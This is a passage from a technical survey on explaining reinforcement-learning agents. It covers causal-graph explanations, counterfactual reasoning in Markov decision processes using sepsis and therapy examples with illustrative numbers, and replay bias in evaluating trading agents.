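The alternative action, a vasopressor, acts directly on blood pressure. Urine output serves as the measure of organ function. In the learned equations, fluids restore blood volume and raise blood pressure by 6 mmHg. The vasopressor raises it by 4 mmHg if blood volume is low and by 12 if fluids have restored it. Each extra mmHg adds 3 ml of urine an hour, and each extra ml adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. (This is an illustration, and neither the graph nor the numbers should guide treatment.)

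| | Blood pressure (mmHg) | Urine (ml an hour) | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 56 | 15 | 70.0% |
| After fluids | 62 | 33 | 73.6% |
| After the vasopressor | 60 | 27 | 72.4% |
| After fluids, then the vasopressor | 74 | 69 | 80.8% |

Shortened to its first and last links, the answer to "why fluids?" would be "To restore blood volume, because better organ function makes survival more likely." This leaves out blood pressure, which is probably the number the doctor is watching.

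The answer to "why not the vasopressor?" would be "Because fluids should bring urine output to 33 ml an hour and the vasopressor only to 27, and better organ function makes survival more likely." This is correct according to the model, but it doesn't explain why the vasopressor would do less. The reason is the low blood volume, which the comparison omits because it isn't in the vasopressor's own chain.

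### Actions that make other actions possible

Another reason to give fluids first, shown in the last row of the table, is that they allow the vasopressor to work properly. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident.

Madumal's group added such chains to their method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They had collected 240 explanations of agents' behaviour from 30 people, who often mentioned a later action that the present one would make possible. Their program therefore predicts this later, or "distal", action with a small recurrent neural network, a type that reads sequences. In the treatment example, the answer to "why fluids?" becomes "Because blood volume is low, and restoring it will enable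 the vasopressor to raise blood pressure."

The researchers also corrected a more basic weakness. They acknowledge that the equations of an action influence model describe the environment, not the policy, so its explanations show why an action would be good rather than why the agent chose it. To represent the choice, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. Explanations now include only variables that the tree used and that lie on the action's causal chain. To answer a "why not" question, the program moves a variable just far enough past the tree's threshold for the tree to predict the other action, then reports the actual and altered values.

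The table compares how often each method correctly predicted the agent's next action. The action influence model's figures are for the best of three types of regression.

| Task | Action influence model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86% | 97% |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 70% | 89% |
| Taxi | 74% | 82% |
| Lunar Lander | 72% | 73% |
| Two-legged walker | 57% | 68% |
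| StarCraft II | 95% | 97% |

The action influence model predicted the action whose equation forecast the largest change. That rule is only a guess about how an agent chooses, so it isn't surprising that a tree trained to copy the agent did better. But the researchers limited each tree to one leaf per action, so the explanation for a given action always uses the same variables. Larger trees, which could give different reasons in different situations, were about as accurate in five of the tasks but less accurate in StarCraft II, at 86 per cent.

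In user studies, both methods helped people predict an agent's behaviour in at least some StarCraft II scenarios, but both depended on a graph drawn by hand.

### Learning the graph from data

Experts can leave an arrow out of a graph by mistake. The treatment graph above has no arrow from fluids to the lungs, where excess fluid can collect and make breathing harder. An explanation based on that graph would omit one of the main reasons to withhold fluids.

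*A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* (2023) replaced the expert with an algorithm called NOTEARS. It looks for a matrix $W$ of arrow strengths that solves

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert X - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

Here $X$ holds $n$ observations of $d$ variables. The first term measures how badly the variables predict one another, and the second penalises extra arrows. The condition is true only if the graph has no loops. The running time grows with the cube of the number of variables. A good fit means the variables predict one another well, which by itself is weak evidence about which is the cause.

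Time can settle the direction. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, allow arrows only from the present state and action to the next state and its outcomes. Their program draws an arrow from an input $u_i$ to a later variable $v_j$ if the two remain statistically dependent when all the other inputs, $u_{-i}$, are known:

$$u_i \to v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

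Conditioning on the other inputs is necessary because the policy creates misleading correlations. If an agent gives fluids whenever the heart rate is high, a high heart rate will predict a rise in blood volume without causing it. That correlation disappears among cases where the agent took the same action.

Next, the program trains neural networks to predict each variable from its causes. The networks' attention weights measure how much each input matters under a particular action, and the program drops arrows with low weights. It then runs the model and the policy forward for several steps and keeps every path that leads to a reward. In a StarCraft II task where the goal was to produce marines, one such path explained why the agent built supply depots. The number of depots rose immediately from 7 to 11, which allowed barracks to increase from 1 to 6 by the third step and marines from 0 to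 6 by the fourth, for a reward of 6.

To check the graphs, Yu and colleagues built an environment with known causes and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action achieved 97.0 per cent, and attention without the independence tests 90.0 per cent. In StarCraft II, attention alone also produced false explanations, such as the claim that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

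The method can still miss real causes. In the marines task, it found no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more income, because the agent had seldom built workers. In Lunar Lander, it found no cause for whether the lander comes to rest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data too, but they also conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration in the agent's policy. The missing arrow doesn't support that conclusion, because it can mean either that there is no effect or that there is too little data to detect one, and neither shows what the policy takes into account.

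Agents were also trained in the causal model's simulations, and they learned about as well as agents trained with denser models that people can't interpret. The model's explanations reflect these agents more closely, because any errors in the model will have shaped their policies too. However, each finished policy is a separate network that chooses actions without using the model.

### CausalXRL: one pair of variables at a time

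Labelling each arrow with an action becomes awkward when an agent controls many units that all act at once. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, therefore removed the actions from the arrows. In their main test, the strategy game MicroRTS, experts chose variables that summarise the state, such as the number of long-range units on each side. For every ordered pair of variables, the program then does the following:

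1. It fits a model that predicts the next change in the second variable from the first variable and all the others. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, known as BART.
2. It estimates the effect of the first variable as $\tau = f(1, x) - f(0, x)$, where $x$ is the values of the other variables. For a numerical variable, 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. It draws an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of its estimates of $\tau$ all lie on the same side of zero.

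The method produces a graph of the agent's general strategy when applied to all the recorded games, and a local graph with a strength on each arrow when applied to a single moment. One local graph suggested that building barracks would lead to long-range units, which would reduce the enemy's heavy units. In the game that followed, a long-range unit from the new barracks destroyed one of the enemy's heavy units.

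The researchers tested whether the variables with arrows into the agent's action in the graph could predict that action. They also compared how long it took to build the graph with their method and with two older methods based on independence tests.

| Task | Variables | Accuracy, CausalXRL | Accuracy, decision tree | Time, CausalXRL | Time, faster older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
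| Lunar Lander | 8 | 88.7% | 85.1% | 0.3 s | 5.1 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2% | 88.3% | 0.5 s | 8.7 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0% | 80.3% | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |

These results are good, but they cover only cases where the graph showed at least one cause of the action, and they don't test the chains that lead from the action to victory. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't claim to recover its internal reasoning.

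The graphs also depend on the threshold, which is 95 per cent as standard. In one MicroRTS example, raising it from 90 to 95 per cent removed five arrows. Two of these matched the rules of the game, in which bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units. The standard threshold therefore misses some real causes to avoid false ones.

### Explaining success and failure by disturbing the agent

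An engineer may care less about a single action than about why a policy does well in some episodes and badly in others. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) investigate this by running the trained agent in a simulator and adding a small random shift to its actions before they take effect. Because the shifts are random, their effect on the reward is not confounded.

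From these episodes, a program learns to reduce the whole record of states and actions to a single number, $Z$, that explains the total reward, $Y$:

$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

The reduction must be consistent under intervention, meaning that shifting the actions and then calculating $Z$ should give the same distribution of results as calculating $Z$ first and then applying a corresponding shift to it. To keep $Z$ readable, the program adds up a separate contribution from each variable at each time step. A heat map can then show which values helped or harmed the agent, and when.

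The method showed that a policy that had learned to swing a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A second policy let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the method identified the change in force that would have prevented this. In simulated table tennis, a robot arm lost reward when it swung forward too early, and it had more trouble with balls that bounced close to the net. The researchers inferred the trouble with these balls by comparing episodes, because their shifts affected only the arm. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this inference.

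The method takes a lot of computation. Each task required 10 million episodes, 100 for each of 100,000 different patterns of shifts. For table tennis, collecting the episodes took about 3,400 hours of processor-core time, whereas training the robot took about ten hours on one processor.

Kekić and colleagues prove that, for one class of causal models, a perfectly consistent reduction is essentially unique if it exists. But the proof assumes that one can try every possible shift. They suspect that infinitely many reductions could satisfy their main training objective when the range of shifts is limited, so they add a penalty to discourage needlessly complicated ones. An engineer could use the method to find where a dosing policy fails on simulated patients, but no hospital could add random shifts to millions of real doses.

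### What a hospital or a road would add

All these tests used games, simulated control tasks or artificial data. Unlike in hospitals or on roads, the agents could generate as much experience as the researchers needed, and the state usually contained everything relevant.

Hidden confounders are the most serious difficulty. CausalXRL assumes that its variables include everything relevant. This is doubtful even in MicroRTS, because unit counts leave out where the units are and how damaged they are. An enemy attack near the base could lead the agent to build long-range units and also kill its workers, and the graph might then show that building long-range units reduces the number of workers. Hospital records also leave out important facts, as in OVISS.

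If the agent gathers its own data, the effects of its actions are no longer confounded, but the causal links between state variables still can be. For example, an infection can separately lower blood pressure and damage the kidneys. Even a trial that randomised fluids could show that they improve survival without showing that they do so by raising blood pressure.

An explanation depends as much on which variables the causal graph includes as on the arrows between them. None of these methods can produce an explanation that mentions the lungs if no variable describes them. Bareinboim and colleagues treat structural assumptions about the environment as part of the definition of a learning task, along with the reward and the permitted policies. A hospital could follow the same principle by publishing the graph with the explanations, so that doctors can check what it leaves out. Choosing variables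 is harder for driving, because the number of nearby cars keeps changing and a fixed list doesn't fit.

Medicine and traffic also contain many feedback loops. Low blood pressure leads to more fluids, which raise blood pressure, which leads to less fluid. A graph without loops can represent this only by treating blood pressure at ten o'clock and at eleven o'clock as separate variables, as Yu and colleagues do. Their method also assumes that variables don't affect one another within a single time step. In records grouped into four-hour bins, fluids, blood pressure and urine output can all change within the same bin. The program might then draw an arrow directly from fluids to urine output, leaving out blood pressure as the intermediate step. CausalXRL allows loops, but they can be hard to interpret. One of its graphs showed heavy and long-range units each reducing the other. An expert player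 at first took this for a contradiction, but it represented a trade-off in what to build.

Finally, a model may describe the world correctly without showing what the policy relies on. Suppose one agent gives fluids because blood pressure is low, and another gives them to everyone in a particular ward. An action influence model would give the same chain, from fluids to survival, for both agents and even for one that chose at random. Checking how well the explanation predicts the agent's actions would identify the random agent, but it might miss the ward-based one if nearly all the patients in that ward have low blood pressure. Nashed and colleagues' method can test directly whether a reward caused a choice, but only for agents that plan with explicit rewards and transition probabilities.

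Until someone has tested the agent itself, an explanation should include only claims that the model supports. For example, a graph of the patient's body can support "Fluids should raise this patient's blood pressure," which a nurse can check at the next reading, but not "The agent gave fluids in order to raise blood pressure," which is a claim about the agent's policy.

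## What would have happened under a different action

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, though a nurse can check whether the fluids they did receive raised their blood pressure. When a patient dies, the family often wants to know whether the patient would have lived with another treatment. Even perfect knowledge of how well each treatment works may not be enough to answer that question.

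### One death and two treatments

Suppose treatment A saves 60 per cent of patients in a certain state and treatment B saves 80 per cent. Both figures come from a huge randomised trial, so confounding is not a problem. An agent gave A to a patient in that state, and the patient died. How likely is it that B would have saved that patient?

The chance that B would have saved this patient may not be 80 per cent, because the patient is one of the 40 per cent whom A fails to save, and B may work better or worse for those people than for everyone else.

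Let $h$ be the share of patients whom A would save and B would not. Since A saves 60 per cent in total, both treatments would save $0.6 - h$. Since B saves 80 per cent in total, the share whom only B would save is $0.8 - (0.6 - h) = 0.2 + h$. The probability that B would have saved a patient who died on A is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 + h}{0.4}$$

The remaining patients, whom neither treatment would save, make up $0.2 - h$ of the total. This share can't be negative, so $h$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and the answer lies between 0.5 and 1.

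| Share of all patients | B never harms anyone A saves | Outcomes independent | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would save | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Only A would save ($h$) | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Only B would save | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Neither would save | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| **Chance B would have saved this patient** | **0.5** | **0.8** | **1** |

In the middle column, whether A works for someone tells us nothing about whether B does, so $h$ is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$.

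The trial can't show which column is right, because A saves 60 per cent of patients and B saves 80 per cent in all three columns. No patient receives both treatments from the same starting point, and a larger trial would only measure the same two percentages more precisely. The clinic example in the background section didn't have this problem because its equations gave every patient's result under both treatments.

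The choice of column could decide a malpractice lawsuit. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, note that a malpractice claim requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the poor care. If a court asks whether the patient would more likely than not have survived on B, a probability of 0.5 falls just short and 0.8 is enough.

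### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, one has to assume something about how chance works. Oberst and Sontag's proposal, the Gumbel-max model, has become the usual choice for MDPs. It gives every possible next state $s'$ a random number $g_{s'}$ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest value of

$$\log P(s' \mid s,a) + g_{s'}$$

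This rule reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, a program infers which random numbers fit what actually happened, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities for the action taken with those for the other action.

In the example, the patient died on A, so the Gumbel number for death must have exceeded the one for survival by more than $\log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5$. On B, the patient would die only if the gap were more than $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$. The gap between two Gumbel numbers exceeds $\log x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$, which is 0.4 for $\log 1.5$ and 0.2 for $\log 4$. The probability that a patient who died on A would also have died on B is therefore $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

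Oberst and Sontag justify the model by a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose that outcome $i$ occurred, and that changing the action changes the outcomes' probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. Then a different outcome $j$ could have occurred only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In other words, the outcome can change to $j$ only if the new action multiplies the probability of $j$ by more than it multiplies the probability of what actually happened. Suppose 25 per cent of patients on A go to an ordinary ward and 30 per cent to intensive care, while on B 25 per cent go to each, and the rest have other outcomes. A patient on A went to the ward. It would be odd to conclude that this patient would have gone to intensive care on B, since B makes intensive care less likely and the ward no less likely. Some causal models that fit the data do imply this, and stability rules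 them out.

If there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that B never harms anyone whom A saves. When there are three or more, a wide range of answers can be consistent with stability alone, and the Gumbel-max model gives one of them.

Oberst and Sontag accept that no data could distinguish their model from others with the same transition probabilities. The assumption can also be medically wrong. If some patients are severely allergic to antibiotic B, it will kill a few people whom A would have saved, even if B is the better drug on average.

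The direction of the error depends on the question. For a patient who died on A, the Gumbel-max answer of 0.5 is the lowest that the data allow. For a patient who survived on A, the probability that B would have killed them is $h/0.6$. The model gives zero, but the data allow any value up to one third. A hospital asking whether a new policy would have killed patients who lived would therefore get the most reassuring answer that the data allow.

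### Rebuilding a recorded case

Most treatment involves a series of decisions, so the calculation has to cover a whole path. For each recorded step, in which action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ led to state $s_{t+1}$, a program calculates

$$\tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)$$

The program calculates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ would have led to $s'$ at a particular moment, given what actually happened then. It does this for every state and action, because a different action on Monday could have put the patient in a different state by Tuesday. The result is a counterfactual MDP whose probabilities differ from one time step to the next. Repeating the recorded actions in it leads to the recorded outcome with certainty.

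Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the counterfactual MDP to find which few changes would have helped most. They allow at most $k$ actions to differ from the record. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best total reward one could expect from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and $c$ changes still available (this $h$ has nothing to do with the share of patients above). If $a_t$ is the recorded action at that point, then

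$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Bigl\{R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\Bigl[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr\}$$

At each step, the program either keeps the recorded action or uses up one change. It works backwards from the last step, as with the Bellman equation, so it doesn't need to try every combination of changes.

Suppose a seriously ill patient received treatment A on Monday, was still seriously ill on Tuesday, received A again and died. On Monday, A had a 60 per cent chance of improving the patient's condition, and treatment B had an 80 per cent chance. On Tuesday, a patient who was still seriously ill had a 60 per cent chance of surviving on A and an 80 per cent chance on B. A patient who had improved by then would have had a 90 per cent chance of surviving on A and a 95 per cent chance on B.

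| Days changed to B | Survival, Gumbel-max | Survival, independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 37.5% | 72% |
| Tuesday only | 50% | 80% |
| Both | 68.75% | 92% |

The first figure is the probability that B on Monday would have improved the patient's condition, multiplied by the probability that an improved patient would have survived A on Tuesday: $0.5 \times 0.75 = 37.5$ per cent. The 0.75 follows from the patient's actual death. A seriously ill patient on A dies only if Tuesday's luck is in the worst 40 per cent, so it must have been in that range. An improved patient on A dies only if it is in the worst 10 per cent, which is a quarter of that range. If B had not improved the patient's condition, A on Tuesday would have led to the same death.

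Tuesday's decision is the more important one under both assumptions. But suppose the doctor asks for the fewest changes that would have given at least a 60 per cent chance of survival. One change is enough if the outcomes are independent, but two are needed under the Gumbel-max model. So the explanation depends on the assumption about chance, even though the medical records are the same.

### Second thoughts about therapy sessions

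Tsirtsis and colleagues tried their method on 73 patients with mild to moderate depression who had received cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial. Each patient had between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five severity levels based on a questionnaire, and the action was the theme the therapist chose from a list of 11. The researchers allowed up to three changes of theme per patient.

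The estimated improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3 per cent for only a fifth. The researchers conclude that most therapists' choices were close to optimal in hindsight. For one patient the average improvement was 9.5 per cent, and the suggested changes clustered around a few sessions, starting when the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The program often replaced work on changing patterns of thought with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up rewarding activities again. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because changing one's thinking is very hard when depression is severe.

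This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one case. The data were also sparse, with at most about 1,400 recorded steps for 55 combinations of severity and theme, or roughly 25 for each, and the method treated the resulting probabilities as exact. The therapist could also see much more than a severity score when choosing a theme. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the Gumbel-max model, and call for tests of other models and for a study with the therapists.

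### Simulated patients who "would have lived"

Researchers can measure how wrong such claims are in a simulator, because they know its rules. Oberst and Sontag built one for sepsis. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and an agent can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off at every step. A patient dies if at least three signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

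The researchers generated 1,000 patient records with a nearly optimal policy that had access to every variable. They then hid glucose and diabetes, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on it. The new policy scored higher than the old one in off-policy evaluation but did much worse in the simulator.

The Gumbel-max model was just as optimistic. About 10 per cent of all the patients died but, according to the model's counterfactuals, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The researchers examined one of these patients in detail and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Glucose problems are rare, so patients in the records with three normal signs usually went home when treatment stopped, and the estimated MDP predicted the same for this patient.

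The claim that the patient would have lived was therefore false. It was still useful, because a reviewer could use it to choose which charts to read, and anyone who saw the glucose readings would have found the fault in the policy. The counterfactual only needs to identify suspicious cases for this purpose, but it must be true before anyone tells a family that another policy would have saved their relative.

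This mistake came from the missing variables, so a better assumption about chance would not have prevented it. The next methods deal mainly with the other problem, where the MDP is correct but many causal models fit it.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

If the data allow a range of answers, one can report the range. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate it across every causal model compatible with an MDP. Let $p$ be the probability of what actually happened, and $q$ the probability of the outcome of interest under the other action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

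$$\max\left(0, \frac{q - (1 - p)}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

For the patient who died on A, $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.8$, which gives 0.5 and 1 again.

The formulas save a great deal of computation. The earlier table had four types of patient because each of two treatments can have two results. In an MDP, a type specifies the next state for every combination of state and action, so there are $|S|^{|S| \times |A|}$ types. With ten states and four actions, that is $10^{40}$. Earlier methods searched over the possible shares of all these types, but Lally and colleagues proved that the answer always reduces to short formulas.

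Ranges as wide as 0.5 to 1 soon become useless over many steps, so the researchers usually add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. The second differs from the older assumption that B never harms anyone A saves. It requires that seeing an outcome never makes that outcome less likely in the counterfactual world, and never makes another outcome more likely if it could have occurred but didn't. Death on B normally has a probability of 0.2, and under this assumption the patient's death on A can't lower it, so the chance that B would have saved them is at most 0.8 and the range narrows to between 0.5 and 0.8.

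The Gumbel-max model can violate this second assumption. In one of Lally and colleagues' examples, the system moved to state 1 when it could also have moved to state 0 or state 2, which were equally likely. From a different starting point, the probabilities of states 0 and 2 would have been 40 and 60 per cent. Given the observed move to state 1, the Gumbel-max model changes these to 35 and 65 per cent, even though that observation seems to favour neither state.

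The new assumptions also produce an odd result. Stability forces the Gumbel-max answer for the patient who died down to 0.5, but the bounds go up to 0.8, because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the observed outcome in each case. For a patient who survived on A, their assumptions imply that B would certainly have saved them too. But if that is true of every survivor, then B never harms anyone A saves, and 0.5 is the only possible answer for the patient who died. The bounds are therefore safer for judging single cases than for comparing them. For asking whether B would have done harm, it seems wiser to drop the assumptions, which the method allows.

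A program that has bounds instead of exact probabilities can look for the actions with the best worst-case result. Lally and colleagues tested such robust policies against Gumbel-max policies on 100 recorded paths in each of several simulations. In a sepsis simulation, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for the robust policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max ones. The robust policies were certain to score higher because they maximise the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much the Gumbel-max policies depend on one unproven model. Results on other measures were mixed. For one sepsis patient whose recorded treatment ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust one, and neither reliably improved on what had happened.

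### When the probabilities are estimates too

So far, the 60 and 80 per cent have been exact, but real probabilities are estimated from limited data. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the bounds to allow for this uncertainty. They put a confidence interval around each transition probability and take the widest range of answers across all the values in those intervals.

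If the trial had only 100 patients on each treatment, and 60 survived on A and 80 on B, the 95 per cent intervals, by the method the researchers use, would be about 50 to 70 per cent for A and 71 to 87 per cent for B. The true survival rates could then be as close as 69.7 per cent for A and 70.8 per cent for B, in which case B might save as few as 1.1 of every 30.3 patients who die on A. Without further assumptions, the lower bound for our patient falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. With 1,000 patients on each treatment, it rises to about 0.39.

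Lally and colleagues then search for a "minimal robust intervention", a policy that changes as few of the recorded actions as possible while still guaranteeing a chosen expected reward under every remaining model. Reversing the search can find which recorded actions were responsible for a success. The idea resembles Halpern and Pearl's actual cause, but unlike their formal test, this method doesn't require a known causal model or known background factors.

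In one simulated example, a robot on a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action was enough to avoid the fire in most cases, but the robot then never reached its goal. With two actions changed, it reached the goal in over 60 per cent of cases. Which action was to blame therefore depends on whether the alternative outcome, or foil, is merely avoiding the fire or completing the task.

Gumbel-max versions of the search often found too few changes, especially in one of the grid worlds and in an aircraft simulation. An engineer relying on them might correct one decision when two needed correcting. The robust method's results were close to those it would have given with exact probabilities, though slightly more cautious for sepsis and aircraft.

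These tests used 100,000 simulated paths for each environment. The OVISS agent learned from only 3,608 patients, so a hospital should expect much wider bounds. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their results, and the researchers leave such confounding to future work.

### Chance that was not settled in advance

All these calculations assume that unobserved facts already determined how the patient would respond to B. The patient's death on A is then evidence about those facts. But some of what happens may be pure chance, and we can't infer anything about B from that part, just as we can't infer how one coin would have landed from how another did.

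*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, August 2026) uses causal models in which an equation can give a probability for each result rather than a single result. From what happened, we can infer only that the same action in the same state would have ended the same way. The possible results of any other action keep their ordinary probabilities, so if there are no hidden factors, B would have saved the patient with a probability of 0.8.

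This matches the figure for independent outcomes, but for a different reason. The independence assumption divides patients into four fixed types, with 12 per cent in the type that only A would save, whereas the nondeterministic view has no such types.

Medicine seems to fall between these extremes, because people differ in lasting ways that affect how they respond to drugs, and two identical patients might still fare differently. Lally and colleagues therefore allow for both chance and a hidden factor that stays the same throughout a case, such as diabetes. This also improves on the counterfactual MDPs described above, which treat chance at each step as unrelated to chance at the step before. A patient whose undiagnosed diabetes causes unusual glucose readings on Monday will probably have them on Tuesday too.

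The user must decide how strong the hidden factor could be. A parameter $\Delta$ limits how much knowing the factor could change the odds of any next state. For example, if $\Delta = 2$, then recorded odds of survival of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) could be from 2 to 1 (67 per cent) to 8 to 1 (89 per cent) for patients with a particular value of the factor. To choose $\Delta$, the researchers hide each recorded vital sign in turn and measure how much the odds change. They use the largest change, assuming that the hidden factor matters no more than the most important recorded vital sign.

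They tested this on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with diabetes hidden. The recorded treatment came from a policy that acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise. The program searched for a better policy for each recorded patient, estimated its worst-case value, and then ran that policy in the full model, which includes diabetes.

| Improvement in total reward | Estimated (worst case) | Actual |
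|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Patients without diabetes | −0.5 | 5.0 |

On average, the new policies did better than both the recorded treatment and the cautious estimates for both groups. Setting $\Delta$ to 1, which ignores confounding, made the estimates too high, especially for patients with diabetes. These averages are rough because the samples had only ten cases each and the results varied widely between cases. But the cautious estimates were too low rather than too high even with an important variable missing, whereas hidden variables in Oberst and Sontag's experiment had made a dangerous policy look good.

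### Counterfactuals for doses

The methods above choose from a short list of actions, so they can count how many actions changed. An insulin pump can deliver any dose, and changing twenty doses slightly may be a smaller departure from the treatment than doubling one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of each change relative to the original dose:

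$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta}$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded dose, $a'_t$ is the alternative, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units adds about 0.5 to the distance. The goal is to find the sequence of doses closest to the original that would have earned more reward.

The researchers train a new policy to find an alternative. It starts from the same state as the recorded case and collects the usual rewards, minus a penalty at the end proportional to the distance $D$. Doctors can also fix the dose in some situations, and the program then optimises only the doses in the others. In one example, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes had a total reward of 12.8 over an hour for keeping glucose in a healthy range. The best alternative earned 13.7, with a distance of 1.13, and still followed a rule to give 0.03 units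 of insulin whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. If the pump gave a dose every three minutes, that distance is an average change of about 6 per cent per dose.

*Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025), Dong's summary of the work, reports that the method found better sequences in over 50 to 80 per cent of test cases across the diabetes simulator and Lunar Lander. A case counted as a success if at least one of several attempts earned a higher reward than the original, so luck may have contributed to some successes.

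Dong and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs no causal model. Without one, however, the method skips abduction, so the program restarts from the recorded state and generates random events afresh. If a patient's glucose rose at noon because of an unrecorded snack, the rerun needn't include the snack, and the alternative doses may look better only because the patient ate less. The result is an intervention rather than a counterfactual, so it shows which doses would suit a patient like this one next time but can't establish that they would have worked better that day.

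The method also needs a simulator that can predict how the patient would respond to different doses. A simulator fitted closely to one person might approximate a true counterfactual, provided it also reproduced that day's meals and exercise.

### How an agent's own trades change the price

Financial exchanges record every order, so an analyst can estimate what a different trade would have achieved by replaying the recorded orders with that trade inserted. This is a standard way to test trading agents, but it gives wrong results when the agent's own orders move the price.

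Suppose an execution agent sold 10,000 shares at the start of an hour, when the price was $10.00, and received an average of $9.98 a share. By the end of the hour, the price had fallen to $9.90. A trader asks how much the agent would have received by selling then instead. If the late sale had also averaged 2 cents below the market price, a replay of the recorded prices gives $9.88 a share, so selling early appears to have gained 10 cents a share.

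But other traders saw the early sale. Suppose they lowered their prices in response, and that this accounts for 6 of the 10 cents by which the price fell. If the agent had waited, the price would have been $9.96 and the late sale would have brought in $9.94. The true gain from selling early was therefore 4 cents. (The numbers are invented.)

The 2 cents are direct impact. A large order uses up the best offers and the rest of it trades at worse ones, and the recorded order book shows how much worse. The 6 cents are indirect impact, the reaction of other traders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains that recorded order books are enough to model direct impact but not indirect impact. As with the two treatments, nobody can observe the same hour both with and without the sale. Selling early gained 10 cents if the agent's sale caused none of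 the fall, and nothing if it caused all of it.

Replay gets less realistic the more an agent trades. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) points out that each recorded order then arrives in an order book that looks less like the one its sender saw. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) considers replay exact if the agent places no orders, and reasonable if its orders are small. Both claims hold when a new agent is tested on a record of other people's trades. But when the question is about a trade the agent already made, the record contains the market's reaction to that trade, so even a replay in which the agent does nothing would show the wrong price.

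Market simulators model how the market reacts to the agent's orders, which replaying historical data leaves out. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) describes two, although it relies on replay itself. ABIDES can include simulated traders who respond to the agent's orders. JAX-LOB, a fast program for matching buyers with sellers, can process orders from such traders as well as historical ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) studies an execution agent in a simulated order book where large trades affect both the price and the orders that follow.

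The accuracy of a simulated reaction depends on the simulator's rules. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) describes one way to set them, by adjusting the simulator until its results resemble those of real trades as closely as possible. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for the market impact that emerges in order-book models that generate artificial orders.

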